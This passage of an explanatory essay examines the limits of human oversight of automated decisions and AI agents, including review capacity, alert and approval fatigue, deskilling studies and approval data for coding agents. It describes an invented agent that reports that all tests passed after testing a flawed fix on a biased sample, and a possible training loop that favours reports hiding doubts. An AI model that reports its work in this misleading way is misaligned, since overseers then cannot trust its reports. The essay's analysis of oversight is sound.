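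That kind of knowledge summarizes many cases. A one-line note that the AI gives too much credit for long answers can direct a reviewer's attention in every test she reads. But to write that note, somebody has to study a lot of graded tests and leave out nearly all of the detail.

Some material has to be summarised because nobody could read it in full. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that overseers of AI agents can't follow long sequences of decisions step by step, so their screens should show the agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions at a level of detail that people can assess quickly. The paper doesn't test this proposal in an experiment. How abstract such reports should be needs testing, and Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh examined this, along with dependency on AI, in their 2026 study of people who supervise decision-making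 teams.

The shortest report an overseer can get is a signal. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes signals that only call for attention from signals that recommend an action. Attention signals take time and effort to use, and less experienced players benefited less from them in the research it describes. Recommendations may work better when people are rushed or tired, as long as the advice is reliable. An overseer can't assume that it is, because checking its reliability is part of her job. If the agency's screen shows "approve", it saves her the most effort in the cases where she most needs to make an effort.

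### Three warning lights for twenty faults

There is also a limit to how far anyone can compress a report, whoever reads it. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called this limit the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in.

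Suppose the agency's software can develop 20 faults, and each needs a different repair. The overseer has a dashboard with three lights, and only one comes on at a time. If she acts on the light alone, she can plan one repair for each light, so at most three of the 20 faults will get the right repair. If all the faults are equally common, she will choose correctly no more than 15% of the time. She can't improve on this by concentrating harder or by varying her response at random, because the same light can come on for several different faults.

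Ashby's version counts outcomes. Assume that no single response produces the same outcome for two different faults. With three responses for 20 faults, the overseer must use at least one of them for seven faults or more, so there will be at least seven different outcomes when the agency wanted only one. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of faults / number of responses.

The law depends on how many different responses the faults require. If the overseer only has to keep wrong letters from going out, a single red light is enough, because she can respond to any of the 20 faults by stopping the mail. She needs more than the light to get the right letters moving again, because she has to know which fault occurred.

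She also doesn't have to act on the first signal. If a light leads her to a second screen with three possible readings, and that leads to a third, she can distinguish 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, more than enough for 20 faults. Good reports often have a similar structure, with a simple first page and more detail underneath. Even without those screens, if three of the faults cause 80% of the trouble and each has its own light, the dashboard will usually lead her to the right repair, though never for the other 17 faults.

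Ashby's law sets only a minimum for how much information an overseer needs. The agency could install 20 lights, but they would help only if the overseer could tell them apart and remember what each one meant. The people who saw all eight parts of the apartment formula had the most information but made the worst estimates.

### Must a good regulator understand the system?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, published by Roger Conant and Ashby in 1970, proves a much narrower theorem than its title might suggest. It does not prove that controlling a system requires understanding it.

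The system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible. They measure this by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, r = h(s).

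The proof covers a regulator that doesn't do this. Suppose that when the wage register fails, an overseer sometimes restarts it and sometimes switches to last month's data, and the two actions have different results. She could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing the action whose result is already more common overall, so she isn't an optimal regulator. If both actions have the same result, alternating between them achieves nothing, and the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

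Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this pairing of states with actions. A clerk whose card lists the right repair for each of the 20 faults meets their definition, even if he doesn't know why the repairs work. If one action produces the best result in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action and needs no information about the system.

Uniform outcomes can also be bad. If software refuses every claim, its outcomes have zero entropy. The regulator in the theorem can match its action to the system's actual state, but a human overseer often has only a summary of that state. The theorem gives no reason to think that an overseer must be able to explain the system, and it doesn't guarantee that one who can will control it well.

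Understanding is more useful when a fault isn't among the twenty on the card. A clerk who knows why switching to last month's data works can guess when it will fail, such as in the month after an orchard closes. This is a practical reason for overseers to understand the system.

### Hundreds of millions of reasons

The European Union requires online platforms to disclose their moderation decisions in great detail. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must state its reasons. All but the smaller companies must also send a record of each decision to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023. The records have standard fields for the type of content, the ground for the decision, the restriction, the dates and the use of automation.

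Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person almost 600 years of full-time work, and platforms have since added billions more. So a database of individual decisions is useful mainly to people who can analyse it as a whole.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared how much each platform moderated, on what grounds, how fast and with how much automation, and found large differences. They also compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. This improved oversight because outsiders could check one set of claims against another.

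The standard fields also caused problems. The researchers concluded that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and that the structure didn't fully suit what the platforms had to report. One original category, "scope of platform service", could cover almost any breach of a platform's own rules. The Commission has since revised the categories. Platforms could also leave out the language of a post, which makes it hard to tell whether they treat one language more harshly than another.

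The largest problem is that the database doesn't contain the posts, and better categories wouldn't fix that. Platforms have to keep personal data out of it, and publishing removed posts there would make them public again. A researcher can count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech, but she can't judge whether any of them was hateful. If a filter blocked the volunteer mask makers under a ban on mask advertisements, every field in the record could be accurate and she still couldn't see the mistake. The database also omits harmful posts that a platform left up, since it covers only restrictions.

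The law has a separate procedure that lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. That may fill some of these gaps, but researchers have to know what to ask for.

### What each summary leaves out

Every report that people can read leaves something out, and each omission makes some faults impossible to see. The database omits the posts, a dashboard omits the files, and a list of main reasons omits the minor ones.

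| Summary | What it discards | A fault that disappears with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's monthly error rate | Which claimants the errors affect | Errors double among seasonal workers but fall among everyone else |
| The average error in payments | Whether each error was too high or too low | Underpayments and overpayments cancel out |
| The main reason for each risk score | Reasons with a small effect | Nationality slightly raises thousands of scores |
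| Each employer's rejection rate | Which applicants each employer rejected | The same people fail everywhere |
| Removed posts by category | The posts themselves, and those left up | A filter mistakes jokes for threats |

An average can hide errors that cancel out. If the software underpays 500 claimants by 100 euros a month and overpays another 500 by the same amount, the average error is zero. Averaging the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction, gives 100 euros and reveals the fault. But that figure would be the same if the software underpaid all 1,000 claimants by 100 euros, so a manager who sees only the second average can't tell whether the agency owes money or is owed it. She needs both averages, but each added figure makes the report a little harder to read.

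An agency can choose its summaries better by starting with the faults it most needs to catch. It could take a copy of last year's decisions, add extra errors to those about seasonal workers, and produce the usual monthly report. If no figure changes noticeably, the report lacks the information people need to find the fault, and the agency should add or replace a figure. If a figure changes but managers overlook it, they need a shorter report or a warning next to that figure.

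To find faults that nobody thought to plant, the agency has to keep the records behind each summary. Then, when fruit pickers start to complain in October, someone can go back through the records and count their cases.

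## Can more review make oversight worse?

To catch more of its software's mistakes, the benefits agency could tell its reviewers to check more files. But a reviewer who already works a full day can do that only by spending less time on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in fields where errors are costly, treats this as a matter of capacity. If V decisions need review, a proper review takes L minutes, and the reviewers have C minutes between them, they can review everything properly only if

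V × L ≤ C.

An agency that exceeds this limit gets hastier reviews. Whether these reviews catch fewer errors in total depends on how much a reviewer learns in the first few minutes with a file.

### 480 minutes and a pile of files

Consider an invented reviewer who works eight hours, or 480 minutes, a day. If she has n files and divides her time equally, each gets t = 480/n minutes. Suppose 5% of the decisions are wrong, and let P(t) be the chance that she recognises a wrong one after t minutes. On average she catches

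0.05 × n × P(t)

errors a day. The result depends on the shape of P, and both of the formulas below are made up to show why. One possibility is a slow start:

P(t) = t² / (t² + 12²).

After one minute she recognises fewer than 1% of errors, because she is still working out what the file is about. After 12 minutes she recognises half, and from then on extra time helps less and less. The alternative is a quick start:

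P(t) = t / (t + 12).

Here she also recognises half of the errors after 12 minutes, but she finds them fastest in the first few seconds, perhaps because many errors are obvious at a glance.

| Files a day | Minutes per file | Wrong decisions among them | Errors caught with a slow start | Errors caught with a quick start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 24 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
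| 40 | 12 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 160 | 3 | 8 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| 480 | 1 | 24 | 0.17 | 1.85 |

With a slow start, the reviewer catches the most wrong decisions when she gets 40 files a day. If the agency gives her 160, she sees four times as many wrong decisions but catches fewer than half as many as she would with 40. With a quick start, more files never lower the total she catches, but each additional file adds less to it.

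She reads 480/t files a day, so her daily catches equal 24 × P(t)/t. She should therefore spend the time per file that gives her the best chance of a catch per minute. Her daily catches peak only if she must study a case for some minimum time before she can understand it.

That minimum can simply come from setup time. Suppose she needs three minutes to open a file and find the right documents, and the quick-start formula applies only after that. She then does best with about 53 files. With 160, she catches nothing because setup takes the whole day.

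Managers may not notice that they have gone past the peak. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that an institution responds to the errors its reviewers detect. If the slow-start reviewer goes from 40 files to 160, the errors she reports fall by half, and her manager may conclude that the software has improved.

The total also falls only if she has to divide her time among all the files. Given 160, she could read 40 properly, let the other 120 through unread, and still catch one error. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who do something similar. They glance at each AI draft to judge its risk, and check it only if the risk is above a threshold. When the queue grows, each minute of checking delays more people, so the threshold rises and more drafts go out unchecked. The model is mathematical and doesn't draw on measurements of real reviewers, but it suggests that an agency under pressure may have many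 "reviewed" decisions that nobody checked.

Extra review can do harm even with a quick start, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If a reviewer overturns 2% of the correct decisions she reads, she corrects 1.0 error and creates about 0.8 with 40 files, but corrects 1.6 and creates about 3.0 with 160. A hurried reviewer may approve more readily and so create fewer errors than this, but the agency would have to check.

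### Two files that disagree

When decisions depend on each other, the best balance shifts towards fewer, longer reviews. Suppose a family's housing file lists four people and its benefit file lists three. Each file looks fine on its own, so a reviewer can't notice the mismatch until she has read both. Even if she spots ordinary errors at a glance, she will catch few of this kind early in a review.

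If she has to read twice as much before a case makes sense, the 12 in the slow-start formula becomes 24, and the best number of files falls from 40 to 20. She catches 0.5 errors a day if she reviews 20 files and 0.4 if she still has to review 40. Both figures are lower than before because these errors are harder to find.

Doubling the 12 in the quick-start formula would not create a peak. Interdependence is a reason for longer reviews only to the extent that it delays the moment when a case starts to make sense.

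It also matters which files she gets. The invented agency issues about 4,000 decisions each working day. If it gives her 40 at random, the chance that she gets both of the family's files is about 1 in 10,000. She would have to look up the second file herself, and a quota of 40 doesn't leave time for that. The agency could instead give her all of a household's files together, so that she learns the household's circumstances only once.

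### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Evidence about time per case comes from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, they then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. Promotion can also change other things about the job, but one would normally expect more senior examiners to do better work.

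Rushed patent examiners err toward granting applications, probably because refusing one requires finding a reason, such as an earlier invention, and that takes time. A benefits reviewer also needs time to find a reason to override the software, so haste will probably make her approve more of its decisions.

This is a measured result, but it fits both curves, because both predict that people do worse on each case when they have less time for it. To tell the curves apart, researchers would need to know whether a hurried examiner stops fewer bad patents in a year even though she handles more applications.

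### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have far more data on divided attention, because their software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and records how they respond. The roles are reversed here, since the software checks the person, but the doctor, like a reviewer, has to decide many times a day whether something deserves a closer look.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after getting too many, especially false ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a study in which doctors overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. It also cites Jessica Ancker and colleagues, who found that the more alerts doctors received per patient visit, the less attention they gave to each.

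At one medical centre in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were later judged clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The centre then cut alerts by 75%, and doctors were more accepting of the new system.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss true warnings. People who approve requests can develop a similar habit, called approval fatigue, and check requests less carefully as they accumulate.

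However, a high override rate can have causes other than fatigue. Sometimes the alert is wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a hospital alert that appears when a doctor opens a patient's medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it. In other cases the alert is correct but irrelevant to the patient, which *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found to be common.

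Doctors may also override an alert to do something sensible. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again. They chose from a list, though, so some may have clicked the most convenient one.

Clinicians override more specific warnings less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes made certain painkillers risky. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The number of alerts per year rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the override rate was 40% in both years. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% of the rest,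 so they seem to have acted much more from judgment than from habit. But the alerts may have been too rare for any one clinician to get tired of them.

One hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often an alert stopped the prescription.

| Level | Alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
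|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The number of alerts alone can't explain this pattern, since warnings were more common than reminders but far more effective. The levels also differed in how serious the problem was, so the table doesn't show how much attention doctors would have given the same alert at a different level. Still, an agency shouldn't count sending its reviewers 50,000 mild reminders as oversight.

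These measured override rates show that people ration their attention, but none shows that adding alerts led doctors to stop fewer dangerous prescriptions. Even systems whose alerts doctors mostly override may do some good. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking decision-support software to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors.

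### Cases for a reviewer who tires

Reviewers are less alert at the end of the working day than at the start, but the software that assigns work to them usually ignores this. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models a queue of cases that an AI passes to people, assumes that the people are always right and leaves fatigue to future research.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, try to account for fatigue. Their program, FALCON, decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image in a series, based on the image and how many the person has already done. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct classification and a penalty for giving the person more or less work than the budget sets. In a typical session it might give the person hard cases early and leave even hard ones to the AI later, when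 the person has become unreliable.

The researchers tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Averaged over different ways of dividing the work between the person and the AI, it was about 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best rival method on each collection. When the person tired quickly, the advantage on the everyday objects grew to 4 or 5 points. Sharing the work also did better than giving all of it to either the person or the AI, but only when the person got tired.

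But these tests used a formula to simulate the person. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% during a warm-up period, and then falls to 70%. The simulated mistakes are random, whereas a tired human probably makes more of them on difficult cases. The formula also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method with real people.

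One fatigue curve was measured in real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. But the test that used this curve was another simulation, this time with colon slides.

Further review can still be useful after a decline of this size. A reader who still finds 66% of what she should at the hundredth film will probably find something by reading the next one. Fatigue lowers the value of each additional case, as both curves for the invented reviewer show, but it lowers the total value only if it also causes enough wrong overrides or makes the next day's work worse.

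### Bainbridge's irony and the Polish endoscopists

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they don't use, so someone who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may be a beginner again when she has to take over. She also loses track of what the process is doing. Because the machine handles the routine work, she takes over only when something unusual happens, which is when she needs the most skill. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training.

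Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people whose job is to check AI's work.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

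The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

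But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics time to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

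The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Either the endoscopists had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

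In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

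| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI was statistically significant. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in their skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

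The Norwegian trial differs from the Polish study in that its endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish endoscopists still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the endoscopists had become less attentive because they were used to having help, more than they had lost a skill.

This would be good news for doctors who stop using AI, but less so for overseers, who work while the system is running. An overseer may also get less practice than an endoscopist, who still performs every examination herself. Together, the two studies make lasting loss of skill look less likely over a period of months, but they can't show what happens to a caseworker who hasn't assessed a claim from scratch for ten years.

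### Breaks, practice and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues think organisations can protect their overseers with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors. A reviewer who misses too many planted errors would get a rest or retraining. They also recommend removing targets that reward people for the number of cases they process. The paper doesn't test any of this, but older experiments support some of it.

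Breaks have been studied the longest. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, unless they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Reading benefit claims is less monotonous, so the right interval for a caseworker may be quite different.

Rotation between assisted and unassisted work has weaker support. Budzyń and colleagues found the decline in the Polish clinics, which were already alternating between the two, so working without AI on some days evidently doesn't guarantee that people keep their unassisted skills.

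The best evidence on planted errors comes from the visual search experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. In 2007 Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that several attempts to correct this failed, but that people missed fewer rare targets after the search was interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. They missed fewer because they became more willing to say "yes", so an agency that copies this method should also expect more wrong overrides.

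Planted errors also take time to review. Suppose 1% of the agency's decisions are wrong, so a reviewer who checks 40 files a day sees about two real errors a week. If four of her files each day contain a planted error, she spends 48 minutes on them, or a tenth of her day. After 25 days she has seen 100. If she caught 50, the agency knows that she catches about 50% of errors of this kind, give or take 10 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure no claimant receives a letter based on them.

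The agency could use the same method to find out whether it is asking for too much review. It would give reviewers 20, 40 or 80 files on different days, in random order, with the same share of planted errors, and count the catches and the wrong overrides. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors in a day with 80 files than with 40, then 80 is more than the number at which they catch the most, and the agency should give them fewer files.

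## What changes when AI agents make the decisions?

Reviewers at the benefits agency get finished decisions, each about a different claim. An AI agent can make dozens of decisions within one task. Most are too small to matter alone, but later ones build on earlier ones. An overseer therefore has to choose which part of the work to review, as well as how much.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI model Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that an agent works in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. A program that reads a claim and prints a verdict has no such loop. An agent that gets an error message can try something else, so nobody can list its decisions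 in advance.

Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data on its business customers were in software engineering, and most of the evidence on overseeing agents also comes from that field. Oversight may be harder in other fields than this evidence suggests, because programmers can often check an agent's work by running it, while checking a legal opinion takes a lawyer.

### Repairing the income rule

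Suppose the agency asks an AI agent to find out why its software refuses so many seasonal workers and to fix the rule responsible. The agent reads the rule and copies 500 refused claims into a test folder. It traces the refusals to the three-month wage projection that ruled out the fruit picker, and proposes using a twelve-month average instead. It rewrites the rule, runs it on the 500 claims, and reports that 180 people would now get benefits and that all tests passed.

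The twelve-month average leads to refusals for people who lost a steady job in the summer, as a caseworker who understood the rule would foresee. The agent's tests couldn't reveal this problem because the old rule granted these people's claims, so none of them are among the 500 refusals. The careless early choice to test only on those refusals made every later step look successful.

| What the overseer inspects | What she could notice | What she could easily miss |
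|---|---|---|
| Each action before it runs | A command that would delete claimants' records | That the test folder holds only refusals |
| The plan | That a twelve-month average hurts people who have just lost a job | A later step that departs from the plan |
| The whole sequence | That every test relied on the same 500 claims | One odd step among hundreds |
| The result | New refusals, if she tries the rule on claims the agency had granted | A copy of claimants' files in an unprotected folder |

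An overseer can prevent harm by checking an agent's plan or each action, but she can check the log and the result only after the agent has acted. That may be early enough if she can undo what it did. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the sample contained nearly a million actions, so about 8,000 were irreversible.

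People take shortcuts at each of these points. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. At the agency, rerunning the tests would be a generic check, while asking who would lose money under the new rule would have exposed the fault.

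### Ninety-seven approvals in every hundred

The most cautious way to oversee an agent is to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, so the user was a gate, in the terms used for benefit claims.

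Developers can reduce the number of approval requests with a sandbox, a restricted area where an agent may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, and at ten seconds per request, approving them would have taken two hours.

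Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Users could be reading the requests carefully and still approve nearly all of them, because most commands are harmless. By contrast, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than danger, because there are many acceptable ways to write a program. Even so, users evidently do object when the question is worth thinking about.

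Anthropic also tested whether users notice danger. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the check had let through.

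Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, though perhaps not all of it, because hasty testers may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, and a full comparison would need to include how many safe commands each blocked.

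Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to let through almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. A manager who requires approval for every action may therefore get no approval at all unless she also controls the settings.

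### When users stop approving and start interrupting

People who use an agent for longer oversee it differently. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

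Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and start monitoring, which would move them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". That is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users who approve nothing beforehand also have to interrupt to change anything. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users let pass.

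Agents can also stop to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may still ask at the wrong moments. If it had been repairing the agency's income rule, it might have asked which folder to use but not whether 500 refusals were a suitable test.

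In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the leading AI companies and government institutes, then published a consensus on research priorities and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. They concluded that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long, complex chains of them. As signs of strain, they cited what companies had told the US government. Anthropic and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft wanted reviewers to see only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

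The contributors recommend choosing where humans make decisions based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Agents that prove reliable would need fewer approvals over time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly argues that anyone supervising many agents has to decide which ones deserve attention, and needs clear criteria for when an agent must pause and ask.

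Much of this evidence comes from companies whose products are more convenient with fewer interruptions. It may still be right, and the workload would be a problem whoever reported it. But it is hard to show that an agent is reliable enough to need fewer approvals. If reviewers check 300 of its actions and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that it makes such mistakes less than 1% of the time. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week could still make almost 100 serious mistakes in that time. The 300 checks are also weak evidence if the reviewers were clicking "approve" without reading.

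How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. An agency choosing between two agents should therefore measure how much review each needs before buying one.

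### Does the design weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the strain on how developers build agents. They describe several ways current designs make careful oversight difficult from the start, in addition to the risk that overseers lose their skills.

The user wants the income rule repaired by Friday, but she must also decide whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and every careful check delays her own work. To judge a request properly, she must remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences, but the screen may show her little more than the next command. The other information she needs is spread over long records of reasoning, tool use and exchanges between components, some of which change or disappear before she can read them.

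Her approvals may also affect how future agents behave, because developers often use people's reactions to train AI models. Suppose an agent can describe the same repair in two ways. One report lists six doubts, and tired users approve it 80% of the time. The other says all tests passed, and they approve it 95% of the time. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour the second report. Later users will see fewer doubts and have less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues infer this possible loop from research on models that flatter their users, and haven't measured it in agents at work.

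They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's usage data suggest that users do adapt in some way, since they change how they supervise, but the data don't show whether they then catch more mistakes.

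Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired person may not read a better log either, so organisations also have to change how overseers work. They disagree more strongly with the idea that well-trained agents will soon need no oversight. That idea relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on human preferences passes on the weaknesses of the people who express them.

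The proposed design changes include asking users to verify consequential steps and presenting a finished unit of work for review. The agency's agent could edit copies of the rule without asking for approval, then show one page listing every past claim whose outcome would change. A caseworker would probably learn more from that page than from 40 separate requests, provided the list included claims the agency had granted. Batching is suitable only for steps that someone can still undo, because the agent has already taken them by the time the caseworker sees the page.

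### Three times the code, half again as many reviewers

Even if overseers stay alert, an agent can produce more than they can read. The most detailed measurements come from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

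| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of this growth, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a rise to 1.46 times. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, because the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

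If the shares in the table apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, people reviewed well over twice as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. These figures show less written scrutiny per change, but they only suggest less thought, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

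He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden decline in the product's quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written.

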